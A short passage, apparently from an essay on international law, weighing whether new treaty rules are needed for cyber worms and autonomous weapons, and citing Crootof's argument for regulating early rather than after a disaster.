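Supporters of new rules respond that existing law is clearest in armed conflict, but most worms spread in peacetime. They also argue that new rules can state that they do not reduce existing duties, and that weak enforcement is a problem for old rules too. A specific rule would at least make it easier to say what the accused state did wrong, though this benefit may be small because some governments avoid precise accusations to keep their own options open.

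People also disagree about when to adopt new rules. Crootof accepts that waiting lets lawmakers learn how a technology works before they restrict it. In the 1960s and 1970s, people proposed treaties on weather modification that proved unnecessary because controlling the weather was much harder than expected. But Crootof thinks states should act early on autonomous weapons, because rules that follow a disaster tend to be too broad and come too late to influence how states build the weapons.
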